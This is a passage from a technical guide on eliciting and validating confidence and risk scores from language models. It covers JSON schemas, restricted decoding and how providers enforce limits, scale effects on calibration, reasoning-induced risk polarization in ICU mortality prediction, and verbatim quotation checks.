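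For Llama the ECE fell even further, from 0.570 to 0.020. At a moderate strength of intervention, the ECE was 0.063 and the Brier score was 0.146. A stronger intervention lowered the ECE to 0.020 but raised the Brier score to 0.161. Calibration improved while the total error grew, so the scores must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

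## Bounds, scales and output formats

When a model outputs a score as text, the reply might contain 92, 0.92, "85–90" or "fairly sure". A program that uses the score needs a single number on a known scale. Developers can ask for one in the prompt, describe it in a schema, restrict the text the model can produce, or check the reply with code. Many systems combine several of these methods.

Stating the bounds in the prompt is nearly enough to keep a model's scores within them when the scale is familiar. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for an integer between two bounds and told them that the lower bound meant no confidence and the upper bound absolute certainty. On a scale from 0 to 100, no model went out of range in more than 0.1% of its replies. On a scale from 3 to 38, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 21.2% across the models. These figures are a little low because they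 include only values that missed the range by more than 5% of its width, so a 39 did not count. In a pilot that did not ask for an integer, about 8% of replies contained a decimal or a range such as "85–90".

### Schemas and restricted decoding

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields that a reply must contain and the values each may take. Most providers use a subset of JSON Schema, a standard for describing data in JSON, the text format in which programs commonly exchange data. For the pharmacist's question about the blood thinner, a schema could look like this:

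```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "evidence": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "Exact words from the letter"
    },
    "reason": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "One sentence linking the words to the answer"
    },
    "answer": { "type": "string", "enum": ["yes", "no"] },
    "score": {
      "type": "integer",
      "description": "Probability in percent that the answer is correct",
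      "minimum": 0,
      "maximum": 100
    }
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "reason", "answer", "score"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword "enum" lists the only values a field may take, and the last line forbids extra fields. The order of the fields matters because a model writes from left to right. If the evidence comes before the score, the quotation can affect the score instead of being chosen after the score is fixed. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Structured outputs*, the reply follows the order of the schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the same behavior for its own models, except that required fields come before optional ones, so a developer can keep the schema's order by making every field required. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may cause the model to refuse, and recommends asking for a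 short explanation instead.

Providers enforce a schema through restricted decoding. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens may come next at any point in the reply. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*v*) the model's probability for token *v*, the restricted probabilities are

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } v \in A,$$

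and zero for every other token. After the characters `"score": 9`, for instance, the grammar for a range of 0 to 100 allows another digit or the end of the number. After `"score": 92` it allows only the end.

Restricting the output with a grammar guarantees the form of the number but can distort its value. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 20, but the model is about to write 95, as it might on a scale of 0 to 100. If its tokens are single digits, it writes the 9, which is allowed. The grammar then blocks the 5 because 95 is out of range, and the number ends there. A score that would have indicated near certainty becomes 9 out of 20. Stating the range in the prompt, even when the grammar enforces it, makes this error less likely. A developer can also run a test batch without the restriction and count how many values fall outside the range.

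### Which providers enforce a minimum and maximum

The main providers differ on whether the limits in the schema above affect generation. xAI's *Structured Outputs* is the most explicit, stating that the company's output engine enforces "minimum" and "maximum" for numbers of any size. Google announced support for both keywords in its Gemini API, through which developers use its models, in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. According to Google's *Structured outputs*, replies follow the developer's schema, but developers should still always validate the values. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, does not support numeric limits in Bedrock, which runs models from several companies.

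| Provider | Documentation as of | "minimum" and "maximum" in the schema |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Supports them, except in fine-tuned models |
| xAI | May 2026 | Enforces them during generation |
| Google, Gemini API | October 2026 | Supports them, but advises a check afterwards |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Rejects the request with an error |
| AWS, Bedrock | 2026 | Does not support them |

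A developer can easily believe that a limit is active when it isn't. Most of Anthropic's code libraries avoid the error by moving the limits from the schema to the field's description, where the model can read them but nothing enforces them. Many of these libraries then check the reply against the original limits, but one of the TypeScript helpers does not, so a score of 140 would pass without an error. Developers could make a similar mistake on Google's cloud platform, which ignores schema fields it does not support and processes the request anyway, according to Google Cloud's *Structured output*.

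Where numeric limits are unavailable, a developer can list the allowed numbers instead. Anthropic and AWS both accept numbers in an "enum", so the list can contain the integers from 0 to 20. Google Cloud supports only text values in such lists.

Even with restricted decoding, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing the reply. Anthropic returns a refusal with the same status code as a successful reply, so the program has to check the field that gives the reason for stopping. If a score is required, the model has to fill it in even when the document is unrelated to the question. OpenAI warns that this can lead to made-up values, and suggests telling the model to return empty values instead. The schema can allow null for a score so that the model doesn't have to give a number.

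### Why clipping hides errors

Because of these exceptions, a program should check every reply from any provider. It should confirm that the reply is complete and that the score is a number of the right type and within the range. If a reply fails, the program can reject it or ask again, preferably explaining what was wrong, since repeating the same request may produce the same mistake. After a fixed number of failures, it should record that there is no score.

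Some programs instead clip out-of-range values to the nearest bound. If a model misunderstands a scale from 0 to 10 and answers in percentages, clipping turns a doubtful 40 into a 10, the same score that a certain answer would get. Clipping also hides out-of-range replies from developers. On the 3–38 scale, about one reply in five from the smallest of Dai and Wang's six models was out of range. A developer who saw that rate would change the scale or the prompt, but after clipping, the log would contain only valid numbers.

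A range check can't catch every confusion of scales. If the schema asks for a percentage from 0 to 100 and the model writes 0.92 to mean 92%, the number passes the check and the program reads it as 0.92%. Requiring an integer catches this error, but not a model that writes 1 to mean 100%.

### How models use a scale from 0 to 100

A scale from 0 to 100 has 101 whole numbers, but models use few of them. Dai and Wang collected answers and confidence scores on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. The table averages the results over the three sets:

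| Model | Commonest score and its share of replies | Answers correct at that score | Share of the three commonest scores | Distinct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 (51.2%) | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
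| Qwen3 30B | 100 (55.8%) | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

Two thirds of Gemini's replies expressed complete certainty, and about a fifth of those were wrong, so high accuracy does not explain the clustering.

The clustering makes expected calibration error (ECE) unstable. With ten equal intervals, the scores 95 and 100 share the top group, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a score of 95, all of them correct, and another 50 a score of 100, of which 45 are correct. Taken separately, the two scores are off by 0.05 and 0.10, for an ECE of 0.075. In a single group, the average score is 0.975 and the success rate is 0.95, so the ECE is 0.025. A score of 90 lies on the boundary between two intervals, so using "less than" instead of "at most" in the code moves a third of the data for Llama 4 Maverick from one group to another.

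Dai and Wang got different ECEs from the same GPT-5.2 answers and scores on the general-knowledge questions: 0.082 with ten equal intervals, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten groups of equal size. (Their text puts the change from ten to twenty intervals at about 13%, but these figures imply 24%.) When a model uses only about twenty values, a developer can treat each value as its own group, which avoids choosing intervals, and report the number of cases in each.

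Clustered scores also make thresholds hard to set. If a system accepts GPT-5.2's answers at a score of 91 or more, raising the threshold to 95 changes very little, because few scores lie in between. Raising it from 95 to 96 rejects a further 42% of all answers. A clinic with enough staff to review 20% of the answers may find no threshold that selects that share. A threshold between two common scores can also fail when the model changes. If a new version favours 90 where the old one favoured 95, a threshold of 93 that used to accept most answers will reject them.

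### Shorter and shifted scales

Dai and Wang then varied the scale and compared the results by metacognitive efficiency, a measure from psychology. It is roughly the share of the available information about an answer's correctness that the confidence score captures. A value of 1 means the score captures all of that information, and 0 means the score does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

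To calculate it, they first choose a cut-off for high confidence. Let *H* be the share of correct answers above the cut-off and *F* the share of wrong answers above it. The function Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a normal curve, and the distance between the two positions is a measure called meta-*d*′:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F).$$

If 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones have high confidence, meta-*d*′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09. Efficiency is meta-*d*′ divided by *d*′, which represents the information available. If *d*′ is 1.46, the efficiency is 0.75.

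The scale from 0 to 20 came out best for every model. These are the averages over the six models and a seventh, Llama 3 8B, which they added for this comparison:

| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive efficiency | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The gain over the 0–100 scale was small for GPT-5.2, from 0.92 to 0.95, and larger for Llama 4 Maverick, from 0.82 to 0.89. Answer accuracy barely changed, and the ECE of the six main models fell by 0.02 to 0.04. In smaller checks on the general-knowledge questions, the gain persisted with more random sampling and with differently worded prompts.

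The 0–20 scale has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100. The models could therefore have scored just as finely on the 0–100 scale using only multiples of five, but they didn't. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's scores were about as varied as if it had used three values equally often on the 0–100 scale and seven on the 0–20 scale. Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often round numbers occur in training text. Two open models put over 92% of the probability of their five most likely tokens on multiples of five, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that training text is the cause.

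Part of the 0–20 scale's advantage may come from how it was measured. The paper rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1 and counts a score as high only if it exceeds a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. At 0.9, both 19 and 20 count as high on the 0–20 scale, but a 9 on the 0–10 scale does not. AUROC needs no cut-off, but the paper reports it only for the 0–100 scale. The paper also calculates *d*′ in an unusual way, from the confidence scores, whereas in psychology *d*′ measures performance on the task itself. The 0–20 scale is still worth trying because it is free and a developer can compare the two scales on a few hundred marked answers.

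Raising the lower bound to 60 made the scores worse. The models still gave scores near 100, and the middle 90% of their scores covered only 3% to 7% of the available range. A model that adjusted to the new range would have replaced a 90 with a 96 and spread its less certain answers down towards 60. GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69, and its ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16. Raising the bound only to 20 made no significant difference. Unusual ranges such as 0–73 also lowered efficiency, and most scores on them were still multiples of five.

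All these prompts defined only the two ends of the scale. On a question with four options, a model with no confidence would still be right a quarter of the time by guessing, but the rescaling turns its score into a probability of 0. Asking for the probability that the answer is correct avoids this, because every number on the scale then has a meaning.

### Giving each level of a rating a meaning

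A rating can't be checked against an outcome because it doesn't predict one. If a model rates the severity of a medication error 7 out of 10, nobody can say whether 6 would have been more accurate. If a second model rates the same error 5, the two may have assessed the danger differently, or they may only have used the scale differently.

The length of the scale can also change a rating. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models rate 5,497 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Once converted to a common range, each model's ratings largely agreed across the scales on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but agreed much less on open-ended tasks, such as judging the quality of a summary. A developer therefore can't expect an old 0–10 rating multiplied by ten to match new ratings on a 0–100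 scale.

In the same study, the models' ratings were closest to those of twelve human raters on the 0–5 scale. That scale had the lowest efficiency of the five that Dai and Wang compared, which ranged from 0–5 to 0–100. The results are compatible because Li and colleagues measured agreement about quality and allowed fractions such as 3.5, while Dai and Wang measured whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and allowed only six values on the 0–5 scale.

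Developers can give a rating meaning by writing a description of each level, with an example. For differences between a discharge letter and a family doctor's medication list, the levels might be:

| Rating | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lists differ in wording only | One has "apixaban", the other "Eliquis" |
| 2 | A record is wrong, but the patient is taking the right drugs | A finished course of antibiotics is still on the list |
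| 3 | The patient may take a wrong dose, with lasting harm unlikely | The lists give different doses of a mild painkiller |
| 4 | The patient may come to serious harm | The hospital stopped a blood thinner, but the doctor still prescribes it |

When each level of a scale has a written description, a reviewer can check a score of 4 by seeing whether the case fits the description for that level. If two models give different scores, the reviewer can compare which description fits better. The descriptions also provide a fixed reference when the developer changes models. They work best when each level depends on something a reader can find in the documents, because a phrase like "moderately serious" is as vague as the number it replaces.

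The descriptions can go in the prompt or in the schema, with an "enum" that allows only the numbers 1 to 4. Anthropic tells customers to keep patients' health information out of schemas, which it stores separately from messages and with less protection, so examples taken from real records belong in the prompt. If the levels are words, the program reading them should ignore capitalization, because Anthropic does not guarantee that the model will reproduce the schema's capitalization exactly.

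A model may still apply the written descriptions of the levels inconsistently. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained as judges did not always follow the criteria they were given. But a reviewer can at least use the descriptions to identify such mistakes.

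## Scoring uncertain outcomes, and what reasoning first does to the score

Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose 100 patients arrive in intensive care with the same age, diagnosis and test results, and 30 of them die there. Nothing in the records separates the 30 from the 70, so the best risk score for each patient is 0.30. That gives a Brier score of 0.21, and no predictor limited to those records can do better on average. A model that gives every patient a 0 risk of death is right about 70 of them but has a worse Brier score, 0.30.

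By contrast, a model that is unsure whether a discharge letter shows that a patient takes a blood thinner can remove its doubt by working through the letter more carefully, because the letter contains the answer. More thought can also improve a risk estimate, for instance if the model considers how dangerous a high potassium level is. But for these 100 patients, better thinking should bring the score closer to 0.30, and only new information about a patient could justify a score near 0 or 1. Statisticians use "aleatoric uncertainty" for the variation among cases that look alike and "epistemic uncertainty" for doubt due to a lack of knowledge.

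Ordinary question-answering tests can't show whether a model handles outcome uncertainty, because their questions have settled answers.

### The Census study and later results

Cruz and colleagues designed their Census tasks to fill this gap and tested 17 models on them. For the income task, each model scored people in two ways, using ten facts about each person. In the multiple-choice version, the score was the token score of the answer that meant a high income. In the other version, the model wrote a number when prompted for the probability.

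With multiple choice, base models and instruction-tuned models (which have had further training to follow instructions) made opposite errors. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' scores were often close to 0 or 1. The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B both had an AUROC of 0.86, but the base version's average confidence was 0.07 below its accuracy, while the tuned version's was 0.22 above.

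The tuned models' extreme scores did not reflect better information. When the researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B only a few facts, starting with place of birth and race, both versions became less confident, as they should. But across all the sets of facts, the standard deviation of the tuned version's scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version.

Asking for a probability improved calibration in most of the tuned models. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05, although its AUROC also fell, from 0.85 to 0.83. But Llama 3 70B's ECE fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, Yi 34B's got worse, and the best-calibrated model differed from task to task. Calibration also differed between groups in ways the averages didn't show. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents scores averaging 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian respondents with the same actual chance of a high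 income.

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 316 tasks from 31 datasets, in areas such as finance, medicine and transport. On many tasks the scores were consistently too high or too low, rather than too extreme in both directions. The models often picked out the facts that mattered but misjudged how common the outcome was. Success on one task was also a poor guide to success on another from the same dataset, so a developer has to test the exact outcome the product will predict.

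Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, measured both kinds of score with one model, an open decision model that they had adapted to medicine. On three sets of medical questions, its confidence had an ECE between 0.03 and 0.06. When it used the first 24 hours of a patient's record to estimate the risk of dying in hospital, its average score was 31%, but only 2.6% of the patients died. The ECE was 0.286, and all of it came from scores that were too high. The model still ranked patients well by risk, with an AUROC of 0.926, although this result may look better than it should because the model had been adapted on notes from the same hospital database that supplied the test patients. A hospital could not have told from the model's good calibration on medical questions that its mortality scores were, on average, about twelve times too high.

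Newer general-purpose models have had mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on *KalshiBench*, a set of questions from a prediction market where people bet on real events. Their ECEs were between 0.12 and 0.40, and only one model had a better Brier score than a forecaster who always gives the overall frequency. Models did much better in *Scalable Delphi* (2026), where GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks with an ECE of 0.016 to 0.041. But they had full information about the benchmarks, and a success rate averages out much of the chance that makes single events hard to predict. Even then, the ranges the models gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

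### How writing reasons first polarizes the score

A doctor who sees a risk of 0.30 will want to know the reasons for it, and a model can supply them by writing its reasons before it gives the score. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,228 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a database of records from a Boston hospital. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-14B, read each patient's measurements and answered whether the patient would die in hospital. The risk score was a token score, the probability the model gave to the answer that meant death.

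When the models answered without giving reasons, their confidence (the larger of the two probabilities) was spread between 0.5 and 1. When they wrote reasons first, it clustered near 1. gpt-oss-120b then gave every patient a risk of either at most 0.0002 or at least 0.9998. Jang and colleagues call this risk polarization. A hospital can't use such scores to decide which of two seriously ill patients to see first.

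It happens because a token score depends on all the text before the answer. Write *x* for the patient's record and *r* for the reasons. The model's overall probability of death is an average over all the reasons it might write:

$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{death} \mid x, r).$$

A single run produces only one *r* and reports the last factor, *P*(death | *x*, *r*). That factor can be close to 0 or 1 even when the average over *r* is not. The model's uncertainty then appears as differences in the reasons it writes from run to run.

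In one run on a patient, for example, gpt-oss-120b listed long ventilation, low albumin and a falling platelet count, and predicted death. In another run on the same patient, it listed a falling need for oxygen, normal kidney function and stable blood chemistry, and predicted survival. The average probability of death over ten runs was 0.9, which is what nine near-certain predictions of death and one of survival would give. Averaging many runs therefore restores a graded score, but each additional run takes more compute.

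Jang and colleagues identify two causes. The more obvious is a verdict just before the score. If the reasons end with "this patient is likely to die", the answer that follows only has to repeat it. By their count, 71.7% of gpt-oss-120b's rationales ended this way, and 44.1% of Qwen3-14B's. But verdicts can't explain everything. More than a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's rationales had none, and the scores that followed were still within 0.0002 of 0 or 1. (The count may have missed some, since gpt-oss-120b itself did the classifying.)

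The other cause is that the models tended to settle on an outcome and mention only the facts that supported it. The researchers told the models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death before deciding, and used the share of ten runs that predicted death as the risk. The extra instruction did little to fix the problem. ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.205 for gpt-oss-120b, with AUROC barely changed, and only from 0.583 to 0.575 for Qwen3-14B.

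In models that process images as well as text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually raised accuracy but made token scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) found that token probabilities were more concentrated when the prompt asked for reasoning. On questions with settled answers, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. Extended reasoning also worsened calibration on the prediction-market questions. Not all the evidence points to harm. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population statistics such as disease rates at three levels of reasoning effort, and more effort brought no consistent benefit.

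A stated score avoids the extreme form of the problem, because a model can still write "30%" after arguing that the patient will survive. Jang and colleagues found that a single stated score after reasoning ranked patients better than the share of runs predicting death, until that share was based on about 30 runs. But stated scores are coarse. Without reasoning, seven values made up 75% of gpt-oss-120b's stated scores for the 3,228 patients, while its token scores took 1,375 different values. Stated scores after reasoning were also still poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.244 on the same task.

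### Reasons for each outcome, and no verdict

Jang and colleagues' method, TRIAGE, changes what the model writes before the score. The model writes one set of reasons for survival and another for death. A heading for the final decision follows, then a single token, 0 or 1, with no summary or verdict before it. The risk score is the probability of 1 relative to 0 at that point, averaged over two runs with the sets of reasons in opposite orders.

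The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to do this in two stages. In the first, a larger model wrote the example reasons. It had to assume that a patient survived and list only the facts in the record that supported survival. In a separate request, it did the same for death. It could not mention the other outcome or invent evidence, and it left the reasons blank if it found no supporting facts. The researchers added the true outcome at the end and trained the small model on the result.

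Because each example contains a case for both outcomes, the small model has to judge how strong the evidence is and can't learn the answer from which case is present. One-sided reasons always support the true outcome, so a model trained on them can learn to copy whichever outcome they support. On one dataset, one-sided training made the scores polarized again.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasons and receives a reward. The reward compares patients with one another. Let σ be the log-odds of death, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), after one set of reasons for a patient who died. Let *S* be the survivors in the same batch, and σ̄ᵢ the average log-odds for survivor *i*. The reward is

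$$R = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (\sigma - \bar\sigma_i)\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose σ is −0.5 and the batch has two survivors, at −2.0 and −1.0. The gap of 1.5 to the first survivor is large enough to avoid a penalty, but the gap of 0.5 to the second is too small and incurs a penalty of 0.25, so the reward is −0.125. The rule is reversed for a patient who survived. The final token also has a separate training target, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

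### Results on five benchmarks

In four of the five benchmarks, models predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital, and in P19 they predict whether sepsis will begin within six hours. Since these outcomes are uncommon, the paper's main measure of ranking is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. When patients are listed from highest score to lowest, precision at any point is the share of patients listed so far who have the outcome, and recall is the share of all patients with the outcome who have been listed so far. AUPRC is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 1, and a random order has an AUPRC about equal to the outcome's frequency. GRU-D, a neural network built for irregular measurements, had the highest average AUPRC of the ten specialized models compared.

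| Benchmark | Patients with the outcome | AUPRC, GRU-D | AUPRC, TRIAGE | ECE, TRIAGE after stage one | ECE, TRIAGE after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | 14.2% | 0.563 | 0.590 | 0.190 | 0.044 |
| P19 | 4.0% | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.149 | 0.039 |
| MIMIC-III | 13.2% | 0.490 | 0.541 | 0.214 | 0.032 |
| MIMIC-IV | 13.4% | 0.592 | 0.616 | 0.174 | 0.035 |
| eICU | 17.6% | 0.564 | 0.587 | 0.172 | 0.038 |

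TRIAGE ranks about as well as the specialized models and also gives reasons. Its average AUPRC was 0.574, against 0.555 for GRU-D, but on most benchmarks the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The two-sided format had a clearer effect. After the first stage on P12, the AUPRC was 0.564 with two-sided reasons and 0.431 with one-sided reasons, even after averaging ten runs of the one-sided version. A model trained to answer without reasons reached 0.534, so one-sided reasons made the ranking worse, while two-sided reasons did not and may have improved it slightly.

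Almost all of the improvement in calibration came from the second stage, and the reasoning format may have contributed little. In the first stage, half of the training patients in each batch had the outcome, which teaches a model that death is much more common than it is. In the second, the batches matched the real proportions. A simpler reward that scored each patient separately gave an ECE of 0.087 on P12, close to the 0.079 from the reward that compared patients. The paper also reports calibration only for methods based on language models. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a correction with two fitted parameters cut the ECE of the mortality scores from 0.286 to 0.007, so a similar correction might make the other methods as well calibrated.

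Two clinicians rated the explanations for 30 patients on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated TRIAGE's reasons more helpful than one-sided ones (4.55 versus 3.93 on average), but no more correct. They gave GPT-5.1 the highest ratings overall, although its AUPRC on P12 was only 0.493. A doctor who chose a system by how convincing its explanations were would have chosen the one with the worse risk scores. The sample was small, and the clinicians agreed poorly about correctness.

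### Whether to explain before or after the score

These results leave developers with a dilemma. An explanation written before the score can push the score to an extreme, while one written afterwards can't have shaped it. The later explanation may still name the facts that mattered, but it may equally give plausible reasons that the score wasn't based on.

TRIAGE offers a compromise. The model gives its reasons before the score, so they can influence it, but it doesn't explain how it weighed them against each other. Two patients with risks of 0.2 and 0.6 might both get a paragraph about high potassium and a paragraph about recovering kidneys. The doctor learns which facts the model listed for each side, but not why the second patient's risk is 0.6. Changing those facts in the record would test whether the score depends on them.

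The order of the output fields matters here too. For the pharmacist's question, it makes sense to put the answer before the score, because a confidence score needs an answer to refer to. With an outcome risk score, putting a yes-or-no answer first makes the model give a verdict before it scores the risk. A developer can leave that field out and have code derive the yes or no from the score. The developer can also get the score without reasons and request an explanation separately, as long as the product does not present the explanation as the source of the score.

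But leaving out the reasons doesn't guarantee a sensible score. Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, had GPT-4o answer only "Yes" or "No" about intensive-care patients with kidney failure. It said yes for 93% of those who died, but no for only 13% of those who survived. This was partly because the question asked whether the patient was at risk of dying in hospital, which was true of many patients who survived.

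### Showing the model similar patients

Text other than explanations can also shift a score. Some developers put the notes and outcomes of similar earlier patients in the prompt, hoping the model will compare cases as a doctor would. An earlier study by Anil and colleagues reported that this improved predictions for cancer patients. But adding the examples also changed the wording of the prompt, and nobody had checked whether randomly chosen patients would work just as well.

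Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, separated these effects. They used hospital discharge summaries from patients with 11 types of cancer, and asked Qwen3-8B whether each patient would survive the next 90 days. The model wrote no reasons, and the risk was the token score for death. On the 5,666 test records, of which 16% ended in death, the averages over the 11 cancers were:

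| What the model read | AUROC | Predicted to die | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's summary, original wording | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% |
| Patient's summary, wording matched to the prompts with examples | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| The same, after five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
| The same, after five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |

The model had been predicting death far too often, and the examples made it do so less. Accuracy rose a great deal, as much with random patients as with similar ones, but both made the ranking worse. Raising the cut-off for predicting death, without any examples, raised accuracy more than the examples did, to 86.5%. That is only a little better than the 83.6% from predicting that everyone will survive, and the higher cut-off missed more of the patients who died.

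The Brier score is misleading here as well. It improved substantially, from 0.227 without examples to 0.144 with similar patients, but was still worse than a simple baseline. Giving every patient the death rate for their type of cancer, without using the summaries, would have scored about 0.13.

The model's scores rose with the number of deaths among the examples. Zhan and colleagues estimated how much each patient's score with five similar examples depended on the model's score without examples and on the number of deaths among the five. On a common scale, the score without examples had a weight of 0.55 and the number of deaths had a weight of 0.43. With random examples, the number of deaths still had a weight of 0.17, although it contained no information about the patient. The share of deaths among similar patients does contain some information, with an AUROC of 0.72 when used alone as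 a risk score. But the patient's own summary was much more informative, and the model relied on it less when given the examples.

A better search for similar patients recovered about half of the loss in AUROC, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, also ranked patients best without examples. Prompt length could also explain the loss, because five examples lengthened the prompt from about 2,700 to 16,000 tokens and models use long texts less reliably. The result could also be specific to the one hospital that all the patients came from, or to the one family that both models belong to. In Anil and colleagues' study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved its AUROC for brain tumours from 0.742 to 0.813 when it read short summaries of similar patients. Examples may help more when they are brief and when the patient's own notes contain less information about the outcome.

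## Tying the explanation to evidence with quotations

An explanation can be convincing even when the score beside it is poor, as the clinicians' ratings in Jang and colleagues' study showed. One way to make explanations easier to check is to require a quotation from the source for every claim. A reader can then compare the claim with the quotation, and software can do some of the checking in advance. A complete check has four parts:

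| Check | Who can decide it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim has a citation | Code, once a person or a model has marked the claims | The quotation may be invented |
| The quotation occurs in the source | Code | The quotation may be irrelevant or out of context, and the source may be mistaken |
| The quotation supports the claim | A person or a model | Other parts of the source may contradict the claim |
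| The explanation leaves out no contrary evidence | A person or a model that reads the whole source | The source may be incomplete or out of date |

These checks apply only to the explanation. They can't show whether the score is right or whether the quoted evidence affected it.

### Matching citations to claims

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied all but the last of these checks to medical answers. They asked each of 14 models 222 questions and supplied the relevant sections of four US guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and follow every claim with a marker containing the section's identifier and a short verbatim quotation.

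A model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, first picked out the sentences that contained a checkable clinical claim, because code can find citation markers but can't identify which sentences need them. Code then assigned each citation to the nearest claim before it.

Both steps affect the results. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, so only 49.6% of its claims had one. If each citation could cover up to three preceding claims, the figure would be 83.5%. The stricter rule makes sense for readers, who would otherwise have to work out which of five quotations belongs to which sentence. Only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792 sentences counted as claims. It often put its evidence in the answer itself, and little was left of those sentences once the software removed the markers.

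### The verbatim check

A verbatim check is a text search with some allowance for harmless differences. The version that Zhang and colleagues used works roughly like this:

1. Take the section that the citation names, and search only there.
2. Look for the quotation character for character. If it occurs, accept it.
3. Otherwise, normalize both texts. Change capitals to lower case, use one form for all dashes and one for all quotation marks, reduce every run of spaces to a single space, and remove reference numbers, bullets and table markup. Then search again.
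4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and ignore fragments shorter than ten characters. Accept the quotation if at least two fragments remain and they occur in the section in the same order.
5. Reject everything else.

Small changes to these rules can let serious errors through. If step 3 removed all punctuation, "1.5 mg" would match "15 mg". Even if punctuation is kept, the quotation "5 mg twice daily" occurs inside "2.5 mg twice daily", so the code should also reject any match that begins or ends in the middle of a word or number.

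Ellipses are even riskier because they can reverse the meaning of a quotation. If a letter says "The patient should not take apixaban before the scan", the quotation "The patient should ... take apixaban" still passes step 4. The fact-checking system tested in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring each quotation to be one unbroken passage, so a model quoting from two passages has to give two quotations. The system also rejects quotations of fewer than two words or eight characters, because a word like "daily" would match almost any medical record.

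A check that is too strict causes the opposite problem, as an audit of a model's quotations shows. Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026), in *TenetBench*, tested whether language models help professionals break their own codes of ethics. A judge model decided whether each answer conflicted with a clause of the code, and had to quote the offending words from the answer. The researchers then looked for those words in the answers. These are the results for 1,343 verdicts:

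| Result of the search | Quotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 837 | 62.3% |
| Match after removing formatting symbols | 288 | 21.4% |
| Shortened or reordered | 133 | 9.9% |
| Not in the answer | 85 | 6.3% |

Under the strict matching rule, more than a third of the quotations appear to be false, but most of these failed because the judge had left out symbols such as the asterisks that mark bold text. Under the most generous rule, the match rate was 93.7%, and 95.1% on the part of the data Anichkov and colleagues released, against their target of 95%. A verbatim rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

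The most lenient rule may accept too much, since a shortened quotation can leave out a qualification, and reordered words are no longer a quotation. Exact matches and those that differ only in formatting together make up 83.8% of the quotations. A program can accept these, flag shortened and reordered quotations for review, and drop any that don't appear in the source at all.

### Repairing quotations and forcing exact ones

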